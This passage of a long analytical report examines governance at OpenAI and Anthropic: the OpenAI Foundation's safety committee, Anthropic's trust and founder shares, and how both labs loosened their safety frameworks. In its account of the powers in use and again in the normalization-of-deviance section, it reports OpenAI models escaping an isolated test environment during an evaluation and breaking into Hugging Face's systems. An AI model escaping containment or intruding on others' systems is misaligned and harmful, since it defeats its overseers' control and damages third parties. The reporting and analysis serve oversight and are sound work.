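A second condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing interests as they usually do. This means they may not release a dangerous model to spare shareholders the harm of a delay.

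OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering decisions such as lobbying. Even under the rule, directors can protect revenue for the sake of the mission if they believe, as OpenAI's founders came to, that only a company with huge revenue can make AGI go well.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power, because it can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the company but attends its board meetings as an observer. The September 2024 document that details the committee's authority is not public.

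The nonprofit has lost much of the power it had under the 2019 structure. It used to control the whole business, and OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI for it to govern. Microsoft's license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. The Foundation now has no special right over AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

### The powers in use

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 provided some evidence that it had. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

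Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The company also agreed to the delays, so they don't show whether the committee could stop a release the company was determined to make.

In a more serious case that summer, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during a July evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible. On June 27, its staff had already traced odd behavior by AI agents to that evaluation but saw no need to stop it.

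The committee's best-known power did not apply here, because it covers releases and OpenAI was still testing the models. The memorandum also lets the committee oversee safety during development, but the committee can act only on what it knows, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. Even for releases, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily makes the decision, on the advice of an internal group, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI has since asked the committee to oversee its investigation of the incident.

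The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". But the memorandum obliges the company to lend the Foundation staff and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the directors can get the committee more staff if it needs them.

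Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on September 9, 2026. His appointment met the requirement for a second independent director within a year. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that buy OpenAI's products, had joined both boards in July.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Sitting on the company's board does let the Foundation's directors see its plans at first hand, whereas the directors who fired Altman in 2023 depended on him for much of what they knew. But the Foundation's directors could also stay well informed by attending the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, as Kolter and Christiano do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger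 than earlier proposals, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

In October 2026, critics marked the agreement's first anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card*. They concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but not the intent. They were harsher on safety, citing the Hugging Face incident, the closure of four safety teams and the absence of the word "safely" from the mission statement. The missing word is the weakest evidence of the three.

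They also call Christiano's appointment a last-minute move, although it came six weeks before the deadline. Their evidence on conflicts of interest is better. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own equity. OpenAI lists D'Angelo as an independent director. His stake gives him a personal interest in how much OpenAI spends on chips, though it doesn't prove that he favored Cerebras.

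Taylor responds to such criticism by saying that the company and the Foundation share one mission, and that the more the company earns, the more the Foundation can give away. He describes the structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". This is true, at least on paper, when OpenAI is compared with Google, which has no nonprofit above it that can halt a release.

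### A public listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September it ruled out a listing that year, and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported that the company was putting safety first. Altman also told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

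Giving up a profitable listing for safety's sake is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI soon had commercial reasons to wait too. By December 1 it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected.

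Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. Even if they do, selling shares to pay for grants would weaken the Foundation's control, because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. A removal needs support from about 90% of all the other shares if the Foundation votes a 26% stake against it, but only two-thirds if the Foundation has sold its stake. Shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

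## Anthropic's trust, charter and founder votes

Anthropic has no nonprofit above it like the OpenAI Foundation. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it tried to protect its mission by separating voting power from financial ownership. A trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, so public shareholders have almost no say in who runs the company.

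### Who elects the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees when full. They own no stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. This right does not expire.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), they give advice, and Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Their main power is choosing directors. The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if the other three voted against it.

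The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, held by a company with seven members. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary (Class A) shares Anthropic issues. That is enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't change the result "regardless of how they vote".

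A majority of the seven founders decides how the Class F share votes, so any four of them control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the merger, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, so the ordinary shareholders decide the outcome.

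*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained members for 90 days. If three were left, two of them could cast the deciding vote. After the share disappears, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

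Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry voting rights only on limited matters. A board committee can refer some of the trust's choices to a staff vote. This gives Anthropic's employees a formal procedure for at least some disputes, which OpenAI's employees lacked when they overruled their board by threatening to resign together.

### What changed after 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as the main protection for its mission. The trust would elect a growing share of the directors until it chose a majority, and shareholders would elect the rest. The founders' votes came from their stock, so their influence would have shrunk as the company sold more shares.

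Investors still had a seat of their own shortly before the public offering. In October 2026, loops found that common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders now decide all three seats through their share, so a director whom investors like can serve only if the founders agree.

Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, had already given its founders a special share that preserves their voting control. Anthropic defends its version by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

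The founders could have kept the 2023 design and relied on the trust alone to protect the mission after the offering. They added their own share instead, which suggests that they didn't think the trust was enough, or didn't want it to be the only body investors couldn't outvote.

### The kill switch

The 2023 design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, since nobody had tried such a trust and it might not work as planned. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics worried that Amazon and Google would use the provision to remove the trustees, but Anthropic replied that neither company owned voting shares.

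Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that a supermajority of shareholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed, a provision they call a "kill switch". Press reports put the threshold at 85% of voting power, but Fried and Reiter give no percentage in their summary. loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its legal charter, and concluded that the provision must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published by early October 2026. The 85% figure is therefore less certain than the share rules in the prospectus.

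It is also uncertain whether the founders' share counts toward the threshold. Anthropic says the share carries 50.1% of the votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally". If the kill switch requires a percentage of total voting power, the natural reading is that the founders' votes count, though a separate agreement could exclude them. The table shows what an 85% threshold would mean if the founders' votes count.

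| Who votes to remove the trust | Share of the total vote | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Every Class A share, without the founders' special share | 49.9% | No |
| The special share alone | 50.1% | No |
| The special share and half of the Class A votes | about 75% | No |
| The special share and 70% of the Class A votes | about 85% | Yes, just |

In this case, investors can't use the kill switch without the founders, even if every investor agrees. This is true whatever the exact threshold is, because any supermajority is more than half. The founders can't use it alone either, but they need only the support of about 70% of the Class A votes, and they own some of those themselves.

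Even if the special share were excluded, the founders could probably stop investors from using the kill switch by voting their ordinary shares, perhaps with a few allies, at least until they give most of those shares away. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. By a rough calculation, that is 14% to 19% of the Class A stock, depending on whether one counts shares that employees and noteholders could still claim. A group with a little over 15% could block an 85% vote.

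If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the founders may not need outside investors at all.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, write mainly about what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors to protect a company's purpose. Critics usually say that these guardians do too little. They gain nothing personally by defending the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares keep pressing them to put profit first.

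Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss the guardians, who don't lose money when the company does badly and so have little reason to avoid a very costly decision. Such a decision may harm investors and also produce the opposite of what the guardians wanted, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream company that campaigns on political issues. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that it would have independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements privately.

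In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because they thought the sales conflicted with their mission. Unilever objected, and the dispute lasted for years. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, other opponents organized boycotts, an activist investor got involved, and Unilever and the directors sued each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

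The directors didn't stop the sales. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently. Until then, the sales could have ended when the company's license expired. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose such costs on it.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the dismissal of Sam Altman, which nearly made investors' stakes in OpenAI worthless. Several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors, so Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to prevent another such crisis, because shareholders still can't dismiss the Foundation.

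Fried and Reiter argue that Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, should be less likely to cause a crisis because they know investors can remove them. If the trustees cause one anyway, investors can end it. Fried and Reiter expect future companies with mission guardians to copy the kill switch.

The Ben & Jerry's case supports part of this argument by showing that sincere, legally independent directors can still make things worse by their own standards. But Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights despite the directors' objections, so the directors were less protected than Fried and Reiter suggest by calling them "fully-insulated." Someone who wanted the directors to succeed could conclude that they needed more power or a better plan, rather than a kill switch.

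OpenAI's directors lost to employees and a supplier, not to shareholder votes. A kill switch might have discouraged them from dismissing Altman, but it wouldn't have helped them explain the decision or persuade the staff to stay. If OpenAI's review was right that the dispute was about trust, the outcome is harder to call a defeat for safety. Fried and Reiter have described a real danger, but they have only two examples of "double trouble", one of them disputed, so they can't show how common it is.

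### Does the argument survive the founders' share?

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic created the founders' special share. Their conclusion depends on investors being able to dismiss the trustees, which they probably can't do after the offering if the founders disagree.

The trustees may still avoid doing too much, because they now have to worry about the founders. If their directors dismissed Dario Amodei without persuading the other founders, the founders could join with investors or employees to remove the trust. This makes a crisis like OpenAI's less likely, which Fried and Reiter predicted for a different reason. It also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, since they may have to stop the same founders whose votes could remove them.

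The kill switch is most useful when the founders and investors agree with each other against the trustees, which is when outside investors least need protection from the founders. Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trust's directors think is too dangerous. Investors who expect the release to raise the share price may help the founders use the kill switch. If the founders instead want to delay the model and investors object, the investors can't remove the trust or elect a different board.

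The founders have also become mission guardians, and investors can't remove them at all. Fried and Reiter's concern about guardians who don't answer to investors applies even more to the founders than to the trustees. Their concern that guardians have no money at stake doesn't apply to the founders, because each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and they would lose a great deal if they ruined the company.

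Anthropic still seems less likely than OpenAI to collapse suddenly. But the claim that its guardians are "more aligned with investors" is now true only to the extent that the founders' interests match those of investors.

### The trustees' record

In October 2026 the trust had four members. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined recently. Mowshowitz calls the trust a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". The description fits these four better than it fits the original trustees of 2023, who included the safety researcher Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

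A trust without AI specialists can still be strong. Trustees choose directors, and Bernanke has more experience of making unpopular decisions under pressure than most AI researchers do. But the board can't stop the release of a dangerous model unless someone recognizes the danger, and the trustees will have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for that.

The trust has elected experienced executives as directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Another of its choices, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on October 7, so for at least four months the trust had not used its right to elect a majority of the board. That left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive normally breaks ties on the board, as loops points out, so Amodei would have decided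 any vote that split along those lines.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he favored the management as a trustee. But if trustees can move into senior jobs at Anthropic, they can gain from staying on good terms with it even though they own no shares. The trust also reportedly pays its members hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and their fellow trustees decide whether they keep their seats.

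So far as is publicly known, the trust has never overruled management. It may have done so privately. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, for example, stayed secret until the Musk trial. Outsiders could judge Anthropic's trustees more fairly if the trustees published the important questions they had considered and any disagreements with the company, leaving out confidential details. Days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as opaque and said its governing terms were undisclosed.

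### Protection from investors, power for insiders

Each barrier that Anthropic has built against investors leaves more power with a few insiders. Amazon and Google are large shareholders that could have challenged the founders, but they can't vote on general matters. The trustees don't answer to shareholders, and nobody outside the trust chooses them. Issuing more stock can't end the founders' majority, so four people can keep it for as long as the share exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observes that the trust and the founders' votes both "concentrate long-term control at the top".

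The first argument for accepting this is that the kind of takeover bid in Hart and Zingales's model can't succeed at Anthropic while the founders' share exists. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes and couldn't choose any directors.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors would have had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they had thought he was the wrong owner, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests, but they can still choose to sell. Anthropic's founders and trustees make it much harder for investors to replace directors who refuse to sell.

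Founder control also need not be bad for shareholders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This gives investors some reason to accept founder control, but it doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, because founders of promising companies are in a better position to demand extra votes.

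Defenders can also say that the founders and the trust check each other. The trust's directors can dismiss a founder from management, and the founders can help remove the trust. This is better than a company that one person controls, as Mark Zuckerberg does Meta. But the arrangement works only if the two groups are willing to disagree. Anthropic chose the first trustees, the trustees have chosen new members since then, and one trustee has already joined Anthropic's management.

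Critics have a stronger argument if they compare the structure with what the founders say they fear. OpenAI's founders wouldn't rely on Musk to give up control, and Anthropic's own constitution counts Anthropic among the groups that might seize power. By that reasoning, outsiders shouldn't have to trust the character of the seven people who hold the majority vote, however good it may be. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well these people serve the mission. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when that benefit becomes expensive.

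The pledges of stock by Anthropic and its founders answer part of this criticism. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that will support charities and possibly people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, about $16 billion at that price, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

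These very large commitments are evidence against the idea that the founders have drifted toward personal profit, although a pledge is weaker evidence than a completed gift. They don't reduce the founders' power, because the fund's shares carry no general votes and a founder can give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to vote the special share. If they keep their pledges, the seven founders will own much less of the company's profits while still holding more than half of its general votes. They would then have less money at stake in a bad decision, which is the problem Fried and Reiter see in mission guardians.

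Anthropic could reduce its founders' control and still protect its mission from investors such as Amazon and Google, or from a hostile bidder. It could ask for outside review before anyone removes its trust, much as Danish foundations need public approval to change their charters. Or it could give the Public Benefit Fund voting shares and let people outside the company decide how to vote them.

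## How safety promises are revised under competition

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It sets out when a dangerous model should be stopped, while the company's legal structure determines who can stop it. The company writes the framework and can revise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened theirs since 2023, and some of their reasons are good. But even if each change is reasonable, together they can lead a company to a position it would never have agreed to at the start.

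### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared this would make the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints fail. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and NASA launched. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

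In her 1996 book on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Engineers had seen O-rings erode on earlier flights and had recorded the damage openly. Because the shuttle returned safely each time, they gradually came to regard some erosion as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches led to no disaster.

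*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes four mechanisms behind the process, drawn from Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. One is production pressure. Challenger's launch had already slipped several times. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by the night before this one, engineers had to prove that it was dangerous.

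Another is false assurance from past success. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. A shuttle with a one-in-25 chance of disaster on every flight would still complete the first 24 safely about 38% of the time, so 24 safe returns were weak evidence that the risk was tolerable. Boeing relied on similar evidence for the 737 MAX airliner, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a new control system was safe because it worked in a military tanker, even though the two versions differed in important ways.

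Structural secrecy can arise without anyone hiding anything, because information about a danger in a large organization often stays with people who can't act on it. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had got used to handling small faults without reporting them. When a valve stuck open in 1979, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor, which partly melted down.

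The remaining mechanism is the weakening of outside oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for checking, and the agency's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

### Does the comparison fit AI labs?

Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI labs. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles. Each model a lab releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next one. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have left, complaining that their labs put products ahead of safety. The labs also write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results.

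False assurance is probably the most serious of these, since past models may have been harmless only because they were weak. In October 2026, METR, a group that tests AI models, judged the risk from misaligned Anthropic models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also resembles the O-ring story, because staff noticed odd behavior beforehand and let the evaluation continue. But one ignored warning doesn't show that OpenAI routinely ignores them.

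*The Normalization of Deviance* acknowledges that an analogy can prove little. It uses three famous disasters because investigators documented them thoroughly, which lets it show how organizations drift toward disaster but not how often. Nobody can measure a model's safety the way an engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring. AI researchers are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and have published a great deal about them. The paper argues that awareness isn't enough if the pressures remain, but concedes that this is hard to verify.

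Kroll and colleagues use the same disasters to reach a different conclusion about AI. They think companies can learn a lot from safety engineering about systems already in use, such as software that allocates health care, and they reject discussion of catastrophes from hypothetical future models as a distraction. The labs' safety frameworks deal mainly with those future models, so someone can accept the lesson of Challenger and still doubt that it applies to those frameworks.

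Loosened policies and departing researchers are consistent with an organization normalizing danger, but also with one that is learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two by comparing the timing of successive versions of a lab's policy with outside events. If a lab is learning, its rules should change after new safety findings, whereas if it is normalizing danger, they should become more permissive after its competitors move.

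### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has kept the best public record for such a test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The table lists the main changes since then, based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its published update notes.

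| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | New risks could emerge quickly |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Requires full tests every six months instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't fall into neat levels |
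| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk hardly changes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause; adds regular risk reports | A pause by one company could leave careless rivals in front |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given |

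Until 2026 Anthropic tightened some of its safety rules and loosened others, and it explained the changes by what it had learned about testing and security. Two of the changes still deserve suspicion. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded partly by doubling the time allowed. Rewriting a rule to fit a breach is how breaches start to become normal, though the three-day delay did no harm and rushed tests are a real problem. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard the same month it first applied the standard to a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that outside observers thought this weakened the standard and that no external body could demand a justification. The timing could be innocent, since a company might reread a rule closely and find mistakes in it just before having to follow it.

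Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so Anthropic often couldn't say whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no single company could put in place some of the safeguards planned for future models. For example, RAND reported that meeting the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

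Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

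Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and two others can show that theirs would be safe enough, but the fourth can't. Anthropic then falls behind on safety with its next model. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Under the policy, Anthropic promises least in a close race with one reckless company, which is similar to the situation the founders gave as a reason for starting Anthropic.

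The best argument for the new policy is that the old one could have made the world more dangerous. A careful company that stops while a careless one continues loses its influence and lets the other set the pace. Anthropic could have formally kept the old promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and admitting the problem was more honest.

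But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching that point. It writes in its policy that the situation in which a pause would help careless rivals "has not yet arisen". The promise was also meant to set an example. Anthropic credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, so it should expect them to notice when it withdraws the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the rewrite a broken commitment and asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

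Version 3.0 looks like normalization by the proposed test, since Anthropic cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. But NASA's engineers gradually stopped seeing O-ring erosion as a warning before the Challenger disaster, while Anthropic announced that it was weakening a promise and still described the danger as serious. The test can show that competition drove a change, but not that a company has stopped noticing the risk. Engineers who have grown used to a danger need someone independent to challenge them. If a company sees the danger but fears its rivals, it needs a rule that binds them too.

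Anthropic has also added obligations. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its board and the trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. It also sets public safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than firm commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of them, an automated search for ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't require it to stop.

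### OpenAI's rivals clause

OpenAI published a draft of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing one further if its risk stayed above "high". The second version, published in April 2025, said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

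OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning, similar to Anthropic's, is that holding back a dangerous capability protects fewer people once it is available elsewhere.

The check on overall risk is the weak point. If five companies are considering the same release, each can reason that its own model adds little risk beyond the other four, and all five end up releasing. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its conditions.

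The 2025 clause lets OpenAI lower its standards in response to a careless rival, whereas the Charter's assist clause had OpenAI help a rival that was careful. Under the 2025 clause and Anthropic's version 3.0, one reckless release could both loosen OpenAI's rules and free Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors.

### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over those years. Compute means the chips and data centers needed to train and run models.

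OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of compute it was promised. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research to help meet its safety goals.

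Disbanding the team could have been sensible, since a separate safety team may have little influence on the people who build products. But OpenAI could have kept its compute promise without the team, and it never published figures showing that it had. A broken promise about a measurable resource is better evidence of drift than a change in general language.

OpenAI's mission statement is a case of the second kind. According to Bizz Buzz, the company filed the version without "safely" in late 2025, around the time of its restructuring. Ebrahim adds that OpenAI has also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, though it still says on its website that the mission requires advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" together. The new wording removes a standard that critics could hold OpenAI to, but they can't infer from it how much the company spends on safety.

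### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build models. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported the same day.

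In February Anthropic refused to promise that it would slow down alone, but in November it did slow down alone. A company can evidently drop a promise and still do some of what it had promised. Outsiders can rely on this less than on a promise, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes.

The six-week delay may not have slowed AI much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China.

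The estimate measures only time, but Anthropic also said it aimed to use the time better. The delay will have been worth much more than three days if 100 skilled people find a serious flaw in the company's safeguards, and less if they return to building models in January having accomplished little.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, to slow the process in which AI builds ever better AI. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the voluntary wait absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of that process from extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the proposed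 legal waits would total 360 to 540. Anthropic could answer that it can't wait 90 days while its competitors don't wait at all, but then the length of the voluntary wait would depend on how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept under competition.

It is also unclear whether the delay cost Anthropic money. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which may have been because investors thought a safer model would sell better, or for some other reason. One morning's price doesn't show what six weeks without a new model will cost. But the rise does suggest that investors weren't putting much pressure on Anthropic to hurry, which is evidence against blaming its loosened promises on shareholders alone.

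### Do legal structures make a difference?

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their promises despite having unusual legal protections for their missions. Lévesque compares the conduct of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find out whether such protections change what companies do. OpenAI has also changed its structure over time, which allows a comparison of its conduct under each one.

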